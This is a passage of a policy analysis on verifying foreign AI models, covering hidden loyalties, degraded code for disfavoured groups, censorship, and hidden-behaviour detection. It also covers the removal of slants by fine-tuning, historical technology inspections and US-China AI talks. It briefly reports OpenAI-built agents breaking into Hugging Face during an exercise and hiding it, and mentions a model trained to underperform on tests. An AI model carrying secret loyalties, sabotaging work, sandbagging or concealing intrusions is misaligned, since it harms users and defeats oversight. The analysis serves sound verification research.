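Only the Qwen result is large. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi wrote the most secure code of the five models, ahead of the American one. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that the firm scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. That averages about 200 runs per model, or seven or eight for each of the 27 user descriptions, and the firm gives no margins of error.

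The appendix also claims that the Chinese models refused the China-related tasks "in all cases" while accepting identical tasks about Russia. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8 per cent. The comparison with Russia is a good idea, because a model that refuses only the Chinese version isn't refusing military work in general. But the results need to be reported more fully. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation to the government and recommends banning the Chinese models from government use.

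### Censorship, side effect or sabotage

China's published rule on "core socialist values" is enough to explain why these models avoid discussing Tiananmen Square. Because the rule is public, the censorship looks more like an open loyalty than a secret one, though the developers do not publish the instructions they train on.

No published rule explains the insecure code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write it, and suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause. This happens when training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. A model that learned to treat Falun Gong as something bad might produce bad work whenever the name appeared. The flaws support this explanation because they were obvious. Some of the code for a Tibetan bank was not valid, and a website for Uyghurs left its administration page open to everyone. A saboteur who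 wanted secret access would more likely have written working code with a subtle hole in it.

Booz Allen found flaws in code that looked correct, but it saw no backdoors and says it has no proof of intent. One of its examples suggests an innocent cause. MiniMax's scratchpad mentioned a rule against helping with military systems, but the model still wrote the code, with more faults than usual. A general rule against weapons work could therefore make code worse for American defence agencies even if nobody had targeted them.

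The four Chinese companies did not respond when Fox News asked about Booz Allen's findings. In February 2025, China's foreign ministry responded to foreign bans on DeepSeek's app by saying that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. This reply was about user data, not model weights.

Comparing versions of a model can help locate the cause of its censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 questions that R1 tended to censor. V3 censored far fewer. This might suggest that DeepSeek added much of the censorship in R1's later training, but the researchers had chosen the questions because R1 censored them, which would make almost any other model look less censored.

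*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 answered a set of 100 questions about China differently from other models, but that a copy hosted by Amazon did not. The company serving a model can evidently change how it behaves, so a test of one copy may not hold for another. The study found no unusual answers about American politics from any model, but most of its comparison models were Western, so a bias they all shared would not have shown up. A Chinese ministry examining an American open model would need different comparison models.

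Researchers who have the weights can also examine a model's internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in both R1 and Qwen3, using a method that finds differences between models without researchers specifying what to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) had less success with a method that ranks prompts by how strongly they appear to trigger a hidden behaviour. A perfect ranking scores 1. On a model trained to do badly in multiple-choice tests, the method's two measures scored 0.87 and 0.94. On DeepSeek's political censorship, which was already well known, they scored 0.22 and 0.21, barely above the 0.16 expected from chance.

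### Retraining the model

The ministry can try to train an unwanted disposition out of its copy. The American search company Perplexity did this with R1 in February 2025. Its experts listed about 300 topics censored in China, and the company fine-tuned the model to answer questions about them. Perplexity reported that the new version, R1 1776, no longer avoided these topics, though it had chosen both the topics and the test itself.

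Training a second model on the first one's answers, known as distillation, may also remove the censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said the evidence showed they existed. But CrowdStrike found that code from a smaller model distilled from R1 often showed even stronger political effects than R1's. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* also reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant.

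These results are compatible if success depends on knowing what to remove. Perplexity could write better answers about Tiananmen Square because it knew that R1 avoided the subject. Someone training R1 to discuss history more freely would have had no reason to check the code it writes for a Tibetan bank. Outright refusals are the easiest to remove. Slanted answers are harder to recognise, and if no test has triggered a backdoor, the ministry has nothing to train against.

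### The cost of an older model

Open models are good but not the best available. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released that spring, about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months, but CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Developers on both sides have since released newer models, so the gap may have changed.

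The average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives CAISI's scores for two Chinese open models and GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 42% | 44% | 78% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39% | 32% (estimated) | 71% |

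CAISI combines such results into one score per model, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

3<sup>(1260 − 800)/200</sup> ≈ 12.5

On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

A finance ministry would probably lose little by using a local model to summarise tax appeals, but much more by using one to search its software for security holes, especially if attackers had a newer model. Careful preparation can recover some of the loss. The security firm SRLabs showed Claude only a list of file names and had it write step-by-step instructions for a code review. A local Qwen model that followed them produced more findings than either cloud model did from a single prompt. The additional findings were not necessarily better,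 but the method would let a ministry keep its code at home while using a foreign model to plan the work.

A state can also build its own model. Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025 with its weights, training data and code, so outsiders can examine how it was made as well as how it behaves. It is much less capable than the leading models, and the universities trained it on Nvidia chips. Singapore's national programme chose a cheaper option the same year, basing a model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. That model may retain any disposition that Alibaba left in Qwen.

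### Whether developers should publish

A state that trusts neither Washington nor Beijing can hold published weights itself, test them with methods it keeps secret and go on using them after relations break down. This gives published weights an advantage over every other assurance discussed so far, because the state does not have to rely on other parties to a treaty, chip manufacturers or fellow keyholders to keep their promises.

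Published weights give criminals the same independence, and their targets could include the ministry's own computers. Moonshot has now released the weights of Kimi K3, whose safeguards the joint British and American assessment had found to be weak. The model scored 32 per cent on a test of turning software flaws into attacks, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, TechInformed reported. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, whereas the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 is therefore less dangerous than the best closed models, but nobody can recall it, and later open models will probably be more capable.

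Publishing a model's weights also does not guarantee that anyone will find what is in them. R1 was one of the most closely studied models, and it had been public for months before CrowdStrike reported the effect on the code it wrote. A developer could limit the spread of dangerous abilities by giving the weights only to selected governments to run themselves. But fewer people would examine the model, and the other governments would still depend on a copy run by someone else.

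## What inspections of distrusted foreign technology have achieved

When a developer keeps its weights secret, a foreign government can examine them only if the developer, and probably its host state, agrees to an inspection. Governments have tried inspecting other technology they distrusted, including telephone equipment, antivirus software, a video app and nuclear missiles. Some inspections satisfied the state that asked for them, while others went on for years and ended in a ban.

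### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

The closest precedent is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire. British telephone companies were buying equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government worried about the risk to national security. Huawei opened the centre in November 2010 and owned it, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, came to approve its programme of work. The staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre every year, chaired by a senior British official with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters interfered.

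The inspectors could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment in copies of British networks. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, the board told the government that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. Two years later, the board offered only limited assurance.

The inspectors had lost confidence partly because they could not connect the code they had read to the equipment in use. A telephone mast runs a binary, a machine-readable file that software produces from source code. To confirm that a binary comes from the inspected code, the inspectors must build their own binary from that code and compare the two. They first tried this in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code. Huawei finished sending complete code in 2017,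 and every new package contained more than the old one.

Even with all the code, the inspectors could not reliably reproduce the binaries, because Huawei's production process relied on outdated tools, some of which gave a different result each time. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported success with a single product. A year later it added that no British company had been able to install that version, because it depended on other software that their networks lacked. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records matches for eight builds, nine years after the first attempt. Huawei had achieved these matches through a special project, and the NCSC doubted that it would keep achieving them. Four British operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the inspectors had to analyse each version separately.

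AI developers could avoid part of this problem because model weights are a single file that a verifier can hash directly, without compiling anything from source code. Reproducing the weights from the training data is harder, and Gensyn has made that step exactly repeatable only for a small model.

The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in Huawei's products in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic errors that any capable attacker could exploit. In one case Huawei repaired a dangerous flaw but added a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and said that it did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects, though a suspicious inspector might have called the added command sabotage. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* said that the company took the concerns very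 seriously and had budgeted an initial $2 billion to improve its software engineering. The centre had therefore taught Britain more about the equipment but had done little to increase its confidence in Huawei.

In January 2020 the government still thought it could manage the risk by keeping Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and limiting it to 35 per cent of the access network, which connects phones and other devices. In May the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer obtain chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products, perhaps with new and untested tools, and that inspectors might never gain confidence in the result. Because Huawei owned the evaluation centre, the sanctions also applied there and appeared to forbid the company from sending it affected equipment and designs. On 14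 July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove all such equipment by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

In *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, Meyer (2020) described the decision as giving in to pressure from the United States and Conservative members of parliament. A Chinese spokeswoman quoted by WorldECR (2020) accused Britain of politicising commercial and technological issues. The political pressure and the technical problem were both real, and both came from Washington. The United States had been able to stop the inspection even though it was neither the inspector nor the inspected party. In November 2020, however, the centre moved to a separate company outside the sanctions and continued examining equipment already in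 Britain.

The arrangement also meant that part of a British intelligence agency could know of a flaw before Huawei was able to repair it, which Huawei's other customers might have disliked. The centre normally reported flaws to Huawei and the British authorities at the same time, but it could delay telling Huawei the details of a flaw of national significance so that Britain could protect itself first, and it did so in 2019. A rival's inspectors who found a backdoor in an AI model would have the same advance knowledge, and might prefer to exploit the backdoor rather than report it.

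### Kaspersky, TikTok and Windows

Kaspersky, a Russian company that makes antivirus software, offered to let many governments at once inspect its products. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and receives new instructions several times a day, so a hostile supplier could do great damage with it. In 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The company moved much of its foreign customers' data to Zurich, opened a transparency centre there in 2018 and later added others around the world. Visitors could read the source code, study past updates and rebuild the program to compare it with the version on sale.

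The US Commerce Department nevertheless banned Kaspersky's software in June 2024. It objected mainly that the Russian government could order the company to hand over data or send a malicious update, which no review of existing code could prevent. Kaspersky had proposed that an independent body verify its products, but the department did not consider this enough. The company complained that the decision rested on theoretical concerns and the political climate. As Kaspersky withdrew from the country that September, an update replaced its program on many American customers' computers with another company's, UltraAV. Kaspersky had arranged this to keep them protected, but some said they had received no warning.

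ByteDance, the Chinese company that created the video app TikTok, offered the United States more control. Under a plan called Project Texas, it moved American users' data to servers owned by the American company Oracle and set up a separate subsidiary to control access. Oracle would also inspect the source code and build the app from it, and the draft agreement would have let the US government suspend the service. Officials rejected the plan. They told a court that the code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle would need three years to review it, even if ByteDance stopped changing it. They also conceded that they had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw.

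Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly extended the deadline, and a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over in January 2026. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX each hold 15 per cent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent. The venture is responsible for retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, while Oracle protects the data and reviews the code. These safeguards closely resemble Project Texas. The main difference is who can give orders to the people running the app, though critics in Congress questioned ByteDance's continuing role as licensor of the algorithm.

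China has responded similarly to American software. Microsoft gave Chinese officials access to Windows source code from 2003, opened a transparency centre in Beijing in 2016 and helped produce a special edition for the Chinese government. Even so, in late 2023 China issued purchasing rules that steered government offices towards Chinese operating systems.

### Crypto AG and neutral ownership

A supplier that appears to have a neutral owner may still take orders from a distrusted government, so choosing one does not reliably solve the problem that sank Kaspersky. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. Over several decades more than a hundred states bought them, many because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the American CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein.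 They arranged for it to sell many customers machines with weakened encryption, then read the messages. The BND withdrew in 1993, but the CIA stayed until 2018, and journalists revealed the full story only in 2020.

The customers had the machines in their own buildings and could take them apart, but this helped few of them, because the machines worked as their designers intended and the weakness was in the mathematics. Proof that each machine matched its approved design would not have helped either, and a matching hash for an AI model has the same limitation.

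Some customers became suspicious. Argentina questioned the company after the Falklands War of 1982 but accepted its reassurances and went on buying. Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the secret owners. Interviews with an AI company's staff could fail for the same reason. Switzerland was not a reliable guarantor either, since a parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign control since 1993.

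An AI company that claims to be neutral would therefore have to prove it. A verifier would need to trace its shares to the real owners, find out who could appoint its engineers and check who designed its training. Neutral ownership still has some value, because a host state that cannot openly order a company to cooperate has to infiltrate it, which is more likely to be exposed. But openness offers better protection than neutral ownership. Governments can now encrypt messages with published methods that mathematicians in many countries have tried to break. Switzerland's Apertus model, with its public data and code, comes closer to that standard than a secret model under Swiss ownership would.

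### Missile factories and nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other more than Britain distrusted Huawei, yet some of their inspections worked well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled a banned missile and went on producing a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah on the same terms.

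The inspectors at Votkinsk also had an X-ray machine called CargoScan. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, the technology policy researcher Tim Fist explains that the machine showed a missile's diameter without revealing secret details of its design. He calls it the key to the treaty, which is probably too strong, since it began work about two years after the treaty took effect. But the machine did make an agreed check acceptable to both sides.

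By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a new banned missile, which Russia denied. Russia put the missile's launch tube on display, but American officials stayed away because looking at a stationary tube would not show how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty shortly afterwards, in 2019.

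Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties. Under weaker systems, inspectors who concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite their visits. Inspectors who examined a declared copy of an AI model could miss a secret copy in the same way.

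Nuclear tests were harder to verify because scientists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much opportunity for spying it would allow, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty that year did not cover underground tests.

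In 1974 the two states agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had still not approved the treaty in the 1980s, partly because American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They relied largely on distant seismometers. Rock at the Soviet test site in Semipalatinsk carried seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size registered about 0.4 higher on the magnitude scale. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive power. Analysts who applied the Nevada scale without correction would therefore have overestimated a Soviet test by a factor of about

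10<sup>0.4/0.75</sup> ≈ 3.4

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion at close range in Nevada in August, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk in September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast it was crushed indicated the size of the explosion. The cable could also have picked up electrical signals that revealed the bomb's design, so the equipment included a device to block them. The experiment let both sides test the methods before relying on them. The two sides agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

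### A measuring device that both sides trust

A treaty to dismantle warheads might require foreign inspectors to examine the inside of a warhead, because a state could otherwise hand over dummies and keep the real ones. A detector can recognise plutonium by its gamma rays, but a detailed measurement could also reveal how the bomb works. Engineers have therefore designed instruments with an information barrier, which take the full measurement but show only a green light for a warhead and a red light for anything else.

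Both sides then have to trust the instrument. The host needs to know that it will not store or transmit the secret measurement, and the inspector needs to know that the host can't turn on the green light at will. Whichever side supplies the instrument might tamper with it, the inspector by hiding a recorder inside or the host by hiding a switch. Even if both sides examine it beforehand, whoever has it last could alter it. The inspector most needs to examine the instrument after the measurement, but by then it may contain the secret, so the host can't let the inspector take it away.

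Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on an instrument for warhead inspections. The host of an inspection could rig such an instrument, but making several identical copies partly addresses this risk. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged a single copy, there would be only a one in ten chance that the inspector used it. But a flaw hidden well enough to escape detection during dismantling could be in all ten. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser reduced this risk by building an instrument around a type of 1970s processor, whose designers had no reason to rig it for warhead inspections.

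In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. Suppose that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another. The host secretly preloads the detectors with 700 and 300 counts, so both finish at 1,000. The inspector sees equal totals and learns nothing about the design, whereas a dummy would normally produce unequal ones. A dishonest host could preload the detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, it must prepare two supposedly identical sets, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A set prepared for a dummy would be used on the genuine warhead half the time and expose the fraud. The chance of escaping ten such rounds is

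(1/2)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.1 per cent

Researchers have demonstrated the principle on metal cubes, but no treaty uses it. Inspectors would also need a genuine warhead for comparison, which they might select from a missile in service.

Inspecting a secret AI model presents the same dilemma. A computer has to read the weights and report only whether they passed. The developer fears that the computer will leak the weights, the rival fears that someone has rigged the result, and neither can safely remove the machine afterwards. A model is easier to handle than a warhead in that each side can use its own computer to examine an identical copy, as in Cankaya's sealed room.

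The results can also leak information. Daley wants designers to test how much a monitoring system reveals when it is questioned repeatedly and when its answers are combined with other data. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a rival free to choose its questions could learn a good deal about the developer's methods. Both sides would need to agree in advance on the program and the number of questions.

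Even with a trustworthy device, AI inspectors would face a problem that warhead inspectors do not. The radiation from plutonium is well understood, but there is no known measurement that reliably identifies a secret loyalty. AI inspectors also have no model proven free of hidden loyalties to use for comparison, whereas warhead inspectors could use a genuine warhead.

### What separated success from failure

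| Case | What the check covered | Did both sides inspect? | Who could change the product later? | Was the distrustful state satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in Britain | Source code and equipment | No | Huawei, through updates | Partly, until 2020 |
| Kaspersky | Source code and updates | No | Kaspersky, several times a day | The United States was not |
| TikTok | Source code and access to data | No | ByteDance, and since 2026 the joint venture | Only after a change of ownership |
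| Crypto AG | The machines, if the customer examined them | No | The company's secret owners | Most customers were, wrongly |
| INF missile factories | Size and type of missiles leaving the gate | Yes | Nobody remotely | Yes, while the inspections lasted |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Size of two explosions | Yes | Nobody, since the explosions were over | Yes |

Satisfaction alone is a poor measure of success. Crypto AG's customers were satisfied with cipher machines that had been secretly weakened. The INF inspections are more convincing because inspectors had a narrow physical question to settle, which left little room for argument. Software inspections can be nearly as conclusive when a verifier only needs to know whether two files are identical. It is much harder to determine whether two billion lines of code or a trillion weights contain anything hostile.

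Each superpower had a reason to allow inspections at home, because they were reciprocal. If the Soviet Union had obstructed inspectors at Votkinsk, it would have risked losing access to the plant in Utah. Huawei cooperated to keep its British customers, and that incentive weakened once it lost the market. The United States and China could inspect each other's AI developers on equal terms, but a small country's finance ministry has no frontier developer to open to inspection in return.

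More access to Kaspersky would probably not have changed the outcome, because the objection was to Russia's power over the company. Britain had similar worries about China but accepted the risk as long as its inspectors could understand and contain it. Verifying the arms control treaties meant checking only whether a particular missile or explosion broke an agreed limit, which did not require either side to trust the other's government.

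These few cases do not show which condition mattered most. The successful inspections involved physical objects, reciprocity and two governments that wanted an agreement, while most of the commercial ones had none of the three. Control of updates is the condition a developer could most easily change without a treaty. The developer could let a ministry keep the inspected version until the ministry's own inspectors had approved the next one, but the ministry would need a copy that the host state could not switch off.

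## Whether rival governments would accept such assurances

A government can compare two hashes without outside help, but most other checks require inspectors to enter a developer's offices or data centre, examine confidential material, and report on it. A rival government will want to know who appointed the inspectors before it believes their report. In September 2026, American developers and the White House announced two new forms of outside scrutiny, and the United States and China opened a new dialogue on AI. None of these was meant to show foreigners who controls a model, but a check that does so would probably have to build on such arrangements.

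### The candidates for inspector

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to letting them in. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. Evaluators on the premises could learn much more than METR did from answers that company lawyers had reviewed. They might notice an unexplained batch of training data or a system prompt that changed overnight. But their access would depend on a voluntary pledge, which the company could withdraw. The US government might also be able to forbid evaluators living in the United States to disclose a secret order.

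On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is not legally binding. Companies normally choose and pay their financial auditors. If the accord's auditors work on the same terms, they will answer to the developers they audit, and the US president will have chosen the person overseeing the accord.

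Governments appoint the national institutes. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, and the UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a British ministry. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and research institutes, several of them state-run. These bodies have the best technical staff of any candidate verifier outside the AI companies. A ministry in India might accept a British report on an American model, but China would probably distrust it because Britain and the United States share intelligence.

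In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international body called the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Semafor cites a report that China's top diplomat said Beijing was "accelerating" its establishment. China has promoted it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI and coordinate national rules, which is different from inspecting developers. Americans would also object to inspectors based where the Chinese police have jurisdiction.

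| Body | Who appoints the inspectors | What a rival would gain | Why a rival might not believe a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably the company, which admits them voluntarily | Witnesses to daily work | The company can end their access, and the host can give them orders |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Probably the company | A regular outside review | The accord is voluntary, and the president chooses its overseer |
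| National AI institutes | Their own governments | Skilled testers, sometimes with access to unreleased models | They serve the host or one of its allies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its members, if they give it inspectors at all | A possible role for countries without frontier developers | China founded it and would probably be its host |

No rival has good reason to treat any of these bodies as impartial. Their reports could still be useful, because a biased witness is more believable when the testimony hurts its own side. Suppose that a Chinese agency thinks an American model equally likely to be clean or secretly loyal to Washington. It expects an American auditor to pass a clean model 95 per cent of the time. It expects the same auditor to pass a loyal one 80 per cent of the time, through failing to find the loyalty or keeping quiet about it. After a clean report, the probability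 that the model really is clean is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent

The auditor's clean report has barely changed the agency's opinion. But if the auditor reported a loyalty, the probability of one would rise to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05), or 80 per cent. If China's own inspectors would pass a loyal model only 30 per cent of the time, a pass from them would raise the probability that the model was clean to about 76 per cent. These figures are invented, and 30 per cent may be optimistic given how often auditors missed narrow loyalties in experiments. They illustrate why a rival would want its own people to take part in the inspection even if the host's auditors were more skilled.

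The International Atomic Energy Agency chooses who inspects civilian nuclear sites, but the inspected state can refuse individual inspectors. For inspections of an AI developer, the host government and the foreign government could instead each appoint half of a joint team. Each half would need the right to report separately, because the host could block a single report that required its signature. A finance ministry in a small country could hardly staff such a team, though several countries that used the same model might appoint inspectors together.

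### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Chinese and US officials had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the current dialogue dates from September 2026. China's commerce ministry said that it took place within the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, names the chairs as He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. The same officials therefore negotiate over AI, tariffs and farm exports. This arrangement provides regular meetings and powerful negotiators for AI, but a trade dispute could easily interrupt the dialogue.

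On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, including another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). China's State Council confirmed the same terms the next day but called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

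American specialists expect the planned US-China channel for AI incidents to handle accidents. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster VOA, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo says the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

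Such a channel bears on control in one case, when AI agents from one country attack another country's systems. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. If American agents broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, Chinese officials would need to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. Washington could send a message calling it an accident whether or not that was true. Chinese officials could use the developer's logs to find out, but only if they could check that nobody had altered them.

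According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents. Neither his list nor the two governments' September statements covered hidden loyalties, secret orders to developers or a foreign customer's access. Shared testing methods might eventually include tests for loyalty, but a state that handed over its best test would help the other side's developers train models to pass it.

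A few days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. At the summit on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Human control would not rule out control by one state, since a model that took orders from American officials or one that answered only to the Communist Party would meet that standard.

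Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The dialogue's second exchange was due on 27 November. A day later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

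Chinese commentators at the time focused mostly on carrying out existing agreements and resisting new American restrictions. Wu Xinbo, who directs international studies at Fudan University, told Global Times that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, said that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm from its new measures. Neither asked the United States to prove that it does not control American models abroad. China's industry ministry had come closer to that demand in July, when it alleged that Anthropic's programming tool contained a backdoor.

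American officials have mixed cooperation with warnings. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent defends the military understanding but says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the limit of what US-China relations allow. American opinion is not uniform, however, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development.

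### AI 2040's Plan A

The fullest proposal for going further is Plan A, the treaty at the centre of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the extra years as time to make AI safe and spread its power widely. The project presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

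The American and Chinese governments would begin with AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, writes in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten that only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them. Both governments would require these firms to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check that they complied. All new and existing chips would go to data centres that both countries could inspect. Monitors would read the traffic through optical taps, and each side would install devices in the other's data centres to enforce pauses in training.

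Developers would make their internal research open, as in the same group's transparency proposals, partly so that nobody could train a secret loyalty into a model unobserved. Openness would also help companies in other countries catch up, so a finance ministry that distrusted one host could turn to another.

Under the plan, each country would put its newest machines where the other could reach them, such as Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If either side broke the agreement, the other could destroy or seize much of its computing power. This is called mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A government that used the treaty to prepare a surprise move would lose the computers it needed to benefit from that move. According to the plan, a secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam would probably fail.

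This combination of measures would appeal to a rival government worried about control. Inspecting the chips would make private copies harder to run, open research would reveal much of how a model was trained, and the data centres' vulnerability to attack would give both governments a reason to comply. But the threat of attack is unlikely to deter small violations, such as a host doctoring a single tax opinion in its own favour, because the host would know that nobody would bomb a data centre over something so minor.

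### Objections and replies

Critics first object that the plan gives no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a practice is forbidden when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. That might work for a training run far above an agreed limit, but questions about loyalty are seldom so clear. If American inspectors claimed that a Chinese model wrote worse code for Tibetan users, China could answer that this was a side effect of ordinary training. Researchers already disagree about whether DeepSeek-R1 does this at all. Somebody would have to rule on the evidence, and critics doubt that both governments would accept the same judge. If other countries had the deciding vote, either great power could be outvoted.

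One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately kept it loose. They invited critics to propose a better institution and argued that even the loose version would improve on the present, because governments would at least know what the others were building. This is a fair argument for openness, but a weaker one for a treaty under which a failed negotiation could end with the destruction of data centres.

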